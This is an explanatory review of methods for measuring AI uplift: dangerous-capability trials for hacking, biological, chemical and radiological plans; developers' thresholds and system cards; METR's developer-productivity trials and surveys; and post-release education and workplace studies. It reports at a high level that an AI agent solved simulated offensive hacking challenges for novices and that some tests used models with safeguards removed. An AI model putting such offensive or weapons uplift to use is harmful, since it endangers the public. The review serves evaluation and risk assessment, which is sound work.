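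### How quickly a reassuring result expires

The hacking trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without AI. AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates weren't statistically significant.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. This figure could understate the benefit, because if AI helps slower people finish too, they lower the AI group's average speed. The difference could also be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant either.

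The trial was already out of date when RAND published it on 28 May 2026. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself, using models available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and mostly intervened only when a process got stuck.

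The researchers didn't assign people to groups, so this wasn't another uplift trial. It's still more informative about the current threat than the first study because a beginner would have to do little more than start the program, as in AISI's network tests. However, the simulated systems had no defenders, and real defenders also have AI.

Results do expire, but this is much more of a problem for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a model greatly helps novices, a better model with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much, whereas we learn little about a model's successor from finding that the model doesn't help them. A developer therefore shouldn't use a negative result from last year's model to justify this year's release.

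The success rate of people without AI changes slowly, provided they really do work without it, so researchers can reuse a study's tasks and compare new models with the old human results. This works for hacking and written tests, but laboratory work needs new participants each time. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users improve.

Competitions are a cheaper source of data than a trial, but they can't replace one. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so some of the 27-point difference may have existed without it.

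### The wrong people and the wrong route

Many critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had members with postgraduate science degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some training can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do, in which case studying only novices would reveal the uplift too late.

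The usual reply is that there are far more novices than specialists. Suppose 1,000 novices and ten specialists want to cause a disaster, and AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each novice and from 20% to 40% for each specialist. On average, AI would add one success among the novices and two among the specialists. If there were 5,000 novices, it would add five among them. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it makes sense to study both groups.

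*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists mainly gain speed and help with problems, while experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A study of specialists should therefore measure time as well as success. Specialists differ a lot from one another, so it helps to have each person do similar tasks with and without AI.

Even among novices, the average may be the wrong thing to measure. About nine people in Hong and colleagues' control group produced the virus, and five of them had also completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the whole group. If success were mostly luck, we would expect fewer than two of the nine to have completed cloning. A few people were evidently much more able or persistent than the rest. A real attacker is more likely to resemble them, but the trial had too few of them to show how AI affects their performance.

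Another objection is that a study of one route to harm can't show that the others are safe. Gupta and colleagues found that, by their criteria, the model gave significant help with radiological plans but not with chemical, biological or nuclear ones, so a study of biology alone would have missed the radiological help.

Averaging uplift across routes can understate the risk, because an attacker can pick the easiest route. If AI leaves four routes at a 1% chance of success and raises a fifth from 1% to 10%, the average uplift is 1.8 percentage points, but an attacker who knows to take the fifth route gains 9.

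Testing every route with hundreds of people is impossible, so Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. This is sensible where several routes share a bottleneck, but it relies on experts identifying the bottleneck correctly. In the laboratory trial, experts expected cell culture to be hard for novices, but more than half of the control group managed it.

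### What developers do with the results

AI developers rarely published uplift trials until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with reporting one. Anthropic had groups of 8–10 people spend up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

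Groups of this size can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. Anthropic handled the uncertainty cautiously. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Under a rule like this, a small or inconclusive study leads to more protection rather than less.

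Under Amazon's rule, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people used the AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing plan. They set these criteria in advance, which is good practice. But with about 45 people per group, a comparison of new plans would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation, even before the correction for testing many measures. A model could also help a lot with new plans and still pass because it didn't help with existing ones.

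The test of existing plans also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of an extra day's work. Participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, and no group revised its plans without AI.

After finding the radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filters. Amazon then retested the model and found that it no longer met the criteria. This is a good use of an uplift study, although a retest on the same scenarios would show only that Amazon had fixed the problems it already knew about.

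Uplift trials are a small part of the evidence behind a release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten biological evaluations, only one of which has "uplift trial" in its name, and the company's February 2026 card lists two such trials. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not crossed CB-2. OpenAI's system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* similarly places a specialised biology model at the company's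 "High" level but below "Critical".

Novice trials can't settle whether a model has reached the higher threshold, because creating a new weapon would require skilled people. Researchers also can't easily build a safe task that resembles inventing one, so the decision depends on expert judgement under the pressure of a release date. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about *Claude Opus 4.6* in February 2026, supported that model's release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down. In November, he agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

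A threshold result doesn't necessarily describe the product, since the developer may release the model with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity that Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't have. The uplift could differ a lot between the two.

### What a report should disclose

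Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should state what result would show that a model has a dangerous capability and what would rule it out. They should also state which safeguards were on, how they got the best performance from the model, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. They should report any disagreement among staff about what the results meant.

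The full standard covers only tests of AI working alone. An appendix offers provisional advice for uplift studies, such as describing how the researchers recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, how they chose the stand-in task, and what they did to stop the control group from using AI. The advice also includes being clear about what a small study can't show.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plan in advance, name one main outcome, report how many people actually used the AI, disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, and share their data, code and materials. Nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

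It helps to state every result in a fixed form that includes the people, the AI, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The laboratory trial's result would then read, "Among novices in an equipped laboratory, access to mid-2025 AI models changed completion of three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly −9 to +6), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks." This wording is much harder to misuse than "AI doesn't help novices make viruses".

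The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold for new findings, p < 0.005 instead of 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants. This suits productivity claims better than safety claims. It would rightly make it harder for a company to claim that its AI helps people, but in a dangerous-capability study it would also make harmful uplift harder to establish. A developer that treats a model as safe unless the study finds significant uplift would then release dangerous models more often. Setting a margin in advance, as described earlier, avoids this.

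Secrecy limits how far anyone can follow these rules, because publishing the best attack plans or the full scoring guide could help an attacker. So outsiders can't check whether the task was realistic or whether the graders rewarded the right things. They usually can't repeat the study either, because the developer won't give them the version of the model without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing its statement about them. Readers then have to trust that body, but this is better than trusting the developer alone.

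None of this justifies withholding each group's size, its success rate or the interval around the uplift. Hong and colleagues published all of these, along with an account of their mistaken forecasts, after an advisory board considered the risks.

### Questions to ask about an uplift figure

- Who took part, and how different are they from the people we're worried about?
- What could the comparison group use, and how many of them used AI anyway?
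- How many people succeeded in each group, and is the reported figure a ratio of rates, a ratio of odds or a difference in points?
- What is the largest uplift that the interval allows, and would that be acceptable?
- Did participants carry out the task or only write about it?
- Which model did they use, were its safeguards on, and how well does it do alone?
- Has a better model come out since?

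## Measuring productivity gains

Productivity studies share most of the problems of dangerous-capability studies. They also have a newer one, because the workers researchers most want to study often refuse to work without AI, which leaves no comparison group. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, discovered this between two trials of AI coding tools. The first found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The second, reported in February 2026, gave results that METR considers unreliable.

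### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and had an average of five years' experience with their project.

Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. Developers reported their own times,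 including time spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed the code.

| Source of estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| **Measured** | **+19%** |

Even after doing the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on how long it took by 39 percentage points. Their forecasts for individual tasks were reasonably good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

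Using AI was optional, but the developers may have kept using it when it slowed them down because they thought it was helping. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and when AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

### How METR calculated the 19%

Some tasks are much longer than others, so a few long ones could dominate a simple average. METR used a regression on the logarithm of time, which has roughly this form:

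log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI use and 0 otherwise. On a log scale, going from 20 minutes to 40 counts the same as going from two hours to four. The proportional change is e^b − 1, so a coefficient b of about 0.175 means an increase of 19%.

The forecasts adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose the AI tasks had an average forecast of 110 minutes and took 130, while the others had a forecast of 100 and took 100. The AI tasks took 30% longer, but only 18% longer relative to their forecasts. In the trial, the AI tasks were slightly harder by chance, so the adjustment reduced the raw difference from 34% to 19%. Developers had to make their forecasts before the coin toss so that the result couldn't influence the forecasts. It doesn't matter if the forecasts were too optimistic, as long as they were equally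 so for both groups of tasks.

The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these people down, but the size of the slowdown is highly uncertain.

### Was it a fair test of AI?

A common criticism is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only seven of the 16 (44%) had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with and without that experience were slowed down by a similar amount, and that people showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with it. That is some reassurance, but with groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a difference between them.

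Another possibility is that developers used AI more than usual because they knew they were in a study, and several reported using it more. The paper leaves this unresolved. Its summary describes a similar slowdown among developers who reported normal use, but the caption to the relevant chart describes a smaller one.

Developers might also have done more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which could mean more features or just wordier code. But the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

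Becker and colleagues found only three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings, and developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. Dividing the effect by the difference in AI use between tasks that allowed it and tasks that didn't, as in the complier formula, suggests that actually using AI made tasks take about 25% longer.

The best objection is that the setting was unusual. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown seemed to be larger on familiar kinds of task. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that AI slows down most programmers. The tools are also long out of date. The result is now mainly useful as evidence about measurement, because it shows how wrong confident users can be about their own productivity.

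### The follow-up in late 2025

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the data are a poor guide to AI's effect. The new estimates (METR, 2026) are below, alongside the earlier one.

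| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, but the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors on the log scale, treating the trials as independent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Better AI is the obvious explanation, and METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026. However, only ten of the 16 developers returned, and several things besides the AI had changed.

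More developers than before declined to join the trial, saying they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial missed the people who may gain the most.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

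To see how much this matters, suppose developers withhold 40% of their tasks, on which AI would save 50% of the time, and submit the rest, on which it saves 10%. If all the tasks are about equally long,

true average saving = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

The trial would report 10%. Random assignment can't help, because the missing tasks never reached the coin toss.

METR's figure of 30–50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of tasks would be missing and the true average in the example would be 14%. METR believes the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which would limit the bias. It could have estimated the bias more precisely by having developers log every task, including those they withheld, with a forecast for each.

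*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) makes a rough correction for missing data. The pooled data show a 6% time saving, and the saving was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. Assuming that half of the data is missing and resembles the most favourable part of what remains, TFD gets a saving of 20%. TFD presents this as a deliberately high estimate, not as a best guess, and it can't replace data on the tasks that nobody recorded.

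METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for participants to turn down tedious work without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it didn't vary pay at random, so it can't separate the two effects.

**Developers ran several AI agents at once.** Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take three hours by hand. She sets three agents to work, finishes everything in two hours, and records two hours for each task. Her records show a saving of one-third per task, but she saved seven hours out of nine, or 78%. Measuring whole days would avoid this problem, since a day has the same number of hours however many agents are running.

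Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the hardest no-AI tasks, the measured time without AI will be too low, and the trial will understate AI's benefit. A trial should therefore report how many tasks developers completed in each group as well as how long the tasks took.

### Asking people instead

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answer was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Two of the value questions should have given nearly the same answer but didn't.

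There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

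Subtracting the 39-point error from new survey answers isn't a reliable correction, because that error comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. Nobody knows whether today's users are wrong by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

AI developers use surveys too. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it isn't publicly clear what a later claim of a fourfold gain means.

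METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. Managers may be less attached to the tools, but like the workers, they can't observe how the work would have gone without AI.

### Faster at what?

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so the question of how much faster it makes them has more than one correct answer. METR (2026) distinguishes AI's effects on the tasks people did before they had it, the value they produce, and the tasks they do now. It expects the effect to be smallest on the earlier tasks and largest on the current ones.

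Take an analyst with a 40-hour week and two possible products.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 4 | 4 | 10 points |
| Dashboard | 10 | 1 | 5 points |

Without AI, she writes ten reports a week, worth 100 points, and makes no dashboards because they take too long. With AI, she writes eight reports and makes eight dashboards, which is all the company can use. That is worth 120 points.

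- On her old tasks, AI makes no difference, because ten reports still take 40 hours.
- In value, she produces 1.2 times as much.
- On her new tasks, she is 2.8 times as fast, since this week's work would have taken 112 hours without AI.

If the worker is asked in a survey how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she will answer 2.8, even if she answers perfectly. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call products like the dashboards "Cadillac tasks", meaning that the gain in speed is far larger than the gain in value.

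The same problem affects estimates from records of people working with AI. METR (2026) compared the time its technical staff spent on work with a coding agent to how long it estimated the same work would take without one. The estimated time saving is only a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because staff would never have done some of that work without the agent.

### Time, output, quality, value and rework

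| What to measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours to finish a task chosen beforehand | People may do the task worse, or run several at once |
| Output | Lines of code, or batches of code submitted | AI can write more code to do the same thing |
| Quality | Whether a reviewer who doesn't know about the AI accepts it | Reviewers may miss problems that appear later |
| Value | Sales, or problems solved for users | It is slow to appear and has many other causes |
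| Rework | Hours spent on fixes in the next three months | It needs a long follow-up |

Here is an invented example of how the time measure can go wrong.

| Hours per feature | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8 | 5 |
| Review by a colleague | 1 | 2 |
| Fixes over three months | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9.5** |

The saving is 38% for the programmer but only 5% for the company. A study that stopped measuring when she submitted the code would report the 38% figure. METR's first trial also counted the time spent on programmers' own changes after review, but not their colleagues' time or later fixes.

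Counts of output have been particularly misleading for software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research led by Mert Demirer in which developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software than developers without it. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or reviews. This doesn't prove that the extra apps were worthless, since people have limited time for apps, and one app's new users may have left another.

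Company data show a similar gap. O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million of these runs. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. A few very busy teams could account for much of the 59% rise, so the typical team didn't necessarily do more work while delivering less.

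Passing automated tests doesn't establish quality either. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

The research group Epoch AI tries to improve on counting lines of code. For every change merged into OpenAI's Codex project, three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. This stops a thousand trivial lines from counting as much as a thousand difficult ones. But the method still measures speed on new tasks, and it relies on AI models to estimate the time needed without AI. Researchers could check these estimates by timing engineers as they reproduce a random sample of the changes without AI.

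### Anthropic's figures from autumn 2026

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

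None of these is an estimate of uplift, because each lacks a different comparison.

We can't work out a productivity gain from the 90% figure without knowing what the engineers would have produced by themselves. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 while Claude writes 90, and spend all the time she saves checking Claude's. Or she might still write 100 while Claude adds 900 equally useful ones. Claude's share is 90% in both cases, but total output is unchanged in the first and ten times as high in the second.

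The 45-fold increase does have a comparison, but it's with 2024. Staff, projects and coding habits have all changed since then, and the filing has no group of 2026 engineers working without Claude. More code also isn't the same as more progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked through an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times as much code per contributor. In his simplest model,

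researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies their research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps with nothing else.

Kwa shows that this answer barely depends on whether code can substitute for other research work, such as thinking and planning. This is true for eight only by coincidence, and it doesn't hold for 45. Putting both figures into his equations gives the following.

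| Can extra code replace other work? | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

So even if every line were as useful as before, the new figure would be consistent with anything from about 4 to 12 times the output. The lines are probably less useful, though. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa also describes METR staff generating a lot of barely useful code that they would never have written by hand.

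People need to check the 26% figure, and it should be paired with an estimate of how long the work would have taken them. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, which creates the marking problem described earlier. Even if the figure is right, the uplift could be small. If Claude's share frees 26% of staff time for equally useful work, output rises by a factor of about 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74), but if supervising Claude takes as long as doing the work, output doesn't rise at all. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% itself, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

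*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week outside assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

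Each researcher's gain can be larger than a doubling even if the pace of AI progress only doubles, because progress also depends on computing power. One formula that Kwa cites raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, so a 3.7-fold gain in labour roughly doubles the pace. METR's estimate is much closer to what we want to know than a count of code, but it too compares one period with another, and outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

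### What can replace a group without AI?

| Replacement | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older AI model | The gain from upgrading | It misses what the older model already adds |
| A capped AI budget | The gain from using more AI | Most of the benefit may come from the first few dollars |
| Random short periods without AI | The immediate cost of losing AI | People put work off until the AI comes back |
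| Fixed tasks done by fresh workers | The gain on those tasks | The tasks may not resemble real work |

**An older model** is the baseline people accept most readily. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR counted only hours of active human work, which avoids confusion from several agents running at once.

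This is only one task, though, and its result is unusually easy to measure. Timing how soon people match an earlier result can also overstate the benefit. If both groups had nearly reached the best possible running time, Fable 5 would save hours of work but produce a program hardly any better. The 1.8 figure excludes any benefit Opus 4.6 already provides.

**A capped budget** would give everyone the current model, but with a randomly assigned daily spending limit of, say, $5, $50 or $500. This design suits a company deciding how much AI to buy. If output stops rising at $50, the company can save the other $450. But drawing a line through the three results and extending it to zero spending would understate the total gain if the first dollar's worth of help is the most useful.

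A company could measure AI's effect in people's real jobs by using **random short periods without AI**, such as a few randomly chosen days a month for each person. But people may rearrange their work around those days. If someone postpones two reports until the AI is back, output falls by two on the no-AI day and rises by two on the next, so the measured difference grows by four even though no work was lost. Using whole weeks would reduce this problem, as would waiting after each no-AI period before measuring again. The difference would also grow if people had lost skills while relying on AI.

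A company could adapt METR's survey to recruit people for periods without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but the question was hypothetical. METR proposes making it real by taking away some people's access. If the company picked those people at random from everyone who had accepted the same payment to give up access, they would also serve as a control group.

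With **fixed tasks and fresh workers**, researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones on which AI helps most. Each person does a task only once, so nobody repeats it from memory. Because the work lasts hours instead of months, researchers can afford high pay, and more people may accept a no-AI condition. Researchers should still count everyone who declines after hearing about that condition. The main drawback is less realism, since a newcomer can't bring five years' knowledge of a project to a one-day task, and that knowledge was a likely reason for the slowdown in METR's first trial.

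The measured gain can also depend on which tasks researchers choose. In the earlier example, measuring the analyst on her old tasks would show no gain, while measuring her on her new ones would show a gain of 2.8 times. Researchers could draw half of the tasks from work people did before they had AI and half from work they do now, then report the two results separately. The gain in value should lie between them.

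## Estimating effects after release

Before release, a developer or employer can decide who gets an AI system. Afterwards, most people decide for themselves whether to use it, and users may differ from non-users in ways the AI did not cause. Researchers have five main ways to find a fair comparison.

| Design | Comparison group | Credible when |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | People randomly chosen to go without the AI | They don't get similar AI elsewhere |
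| Random encouragement | People who didn't get a randomly assigned nudge to use the AI | The nudge changes use a lot, and affects results only through use |
| Staggered rollout | People still waiting for access | The people who got it first weren't already improving faster |
| Comparison of trends | Similar people or firms that didn't adopt the AI | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
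| Sudden loss of access | The same users before the loss, or users who kept access | The loss has nothing to do with the work, and people can't postpone the work or switch to another AI |

The first two designs still use random assignment, so they are the most trustworthy where possible. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested phased rollouts and natural experiments, in which an outside event such as an outage determines who has access.

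### Keeping some classrooms without the AI

Schools can create a holdout by giving an AI tutor to only some classes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes were asked to use the Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device while a teacher led the session. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training can't explain any difference between the groups.

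Students with Gemini finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, a large figure that implies a typical year in low- and middle-income countries adds only about 0.2 standard deviations. Students who started out strongest gained most, with an estimated gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student who started one below.

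Google also reports that completing the requested 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. This is a complier effect that counts only the 69% of students who reached 12 hours as users. It assumes that students who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing, so it attributes any progress they made to the students who reached 12. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 standard deviations per hour implies a gain of 0.19 over 12 hours, half as much.

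An AI tutor had a much smaller effect in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. Randomly chosen grades used the online practice platform Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year.

Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. No group in the trial had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't isolate the tutor's effect. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier research on Khan Academy alone would predict similar gains.

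In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the platform's founder, Khan, prefers to focus on the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, 0.14 standard deviations. A district deciding whether to buy the software should expect an effect closer to 0.06 or 0.08, because some students leave the remedial sessions during the year.

Results from universities also vary. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students mostly took on paper under supervision. But in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at one US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

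| Trial | How students used AI | Effect of assignment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons, about 15 hours in total | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | A tutor beside each exercise, which most students seldom messaged | +0.06 to +0.08 per year |
| 19 universities | AI designed by the course's instructors | +0.32 |
| One US university | A tutor built into the course | −0.37 |

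The tests, students and alternatives to AI all differed too, so these results can't be ranked as if they came from one experiment. To repeat the Sierra Leone result, a school would need to copy the lessons as well as buy the chatbot.

### Encouraging people at random

The rules at a university in Chile did not allow Gallegos (2026, *Guidance Over Adoption*) to keep students from using an AI assistant. Gallegos instead sent a random third of econometrics students messages encouraging them to use one built for their course. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm results didn't improve.

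This is very weak evidence about whether the assistant works. With 101 encouraged students and 202 others, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 standard deviations or more between the groups. If a difference of that size came entirely from the extra 11% who used the assistant because they were encouraged to, those students would have had to improve by about 3 standard deviations on average (0.34 ÷ 0.11), enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 700 to the top.

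Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and emailed half of them advice on using the assistant as a tutor. Those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam than the others. The share who used the assistant like a tutor rose by 10 percentage points, so if only these additional students benefited, they gained about 2 standard deviations each, which is hard to believe. The emails may also have helped other students, for example by suggesting prompts for practice questions, and luck could explain part of the gain.

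Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. He may be right, but the first experiment couldn't have detected a realistic benefit from adoption.

### A rollout in stages

A company that can't train everyone at once unintentionally creates a comparison group. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large US software company, most of them based in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

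Agents needed a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also tried not to send a whole team at once. Teammates therefore got access at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents still waiting for access served as the comparison group.

The main outcome was how many customer problems an agent resolved per hour.

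| What the analysis adjusts for | Extra problems resolved per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Month and location | 0.47 | +24% |
| Also each agent's usual performance and experience | 0.30 | +15% |

The first estimate is too high because agents who eventually got the AI were already better. They resolved 2.0 problems per hour before getting it, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7.

Managers chose which agents got access first, which could still bias the 15% estimate. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date on which an agent's company, office and team first got access, instead of the agent's own date. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems solved per hour, or 28%. The estimated effect on chats per hour barely changed, so the evidence that AI made agents faster is stronger than the evidence on how many more problems they solved.

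Staggered rollouts can also bias the estimate if the comparison group already has the AI and is still improving with it. Suppose one group gets the AI in January and handles 2 more chats per hour that month, then improves by another 1 in February with practice. A second group gets the AI in February and improves by 2. If the first group serves as the comparison, the second group's estimated gain is 2 − 1 = 1, half the true effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with methods that avoid this bias and got similar results.

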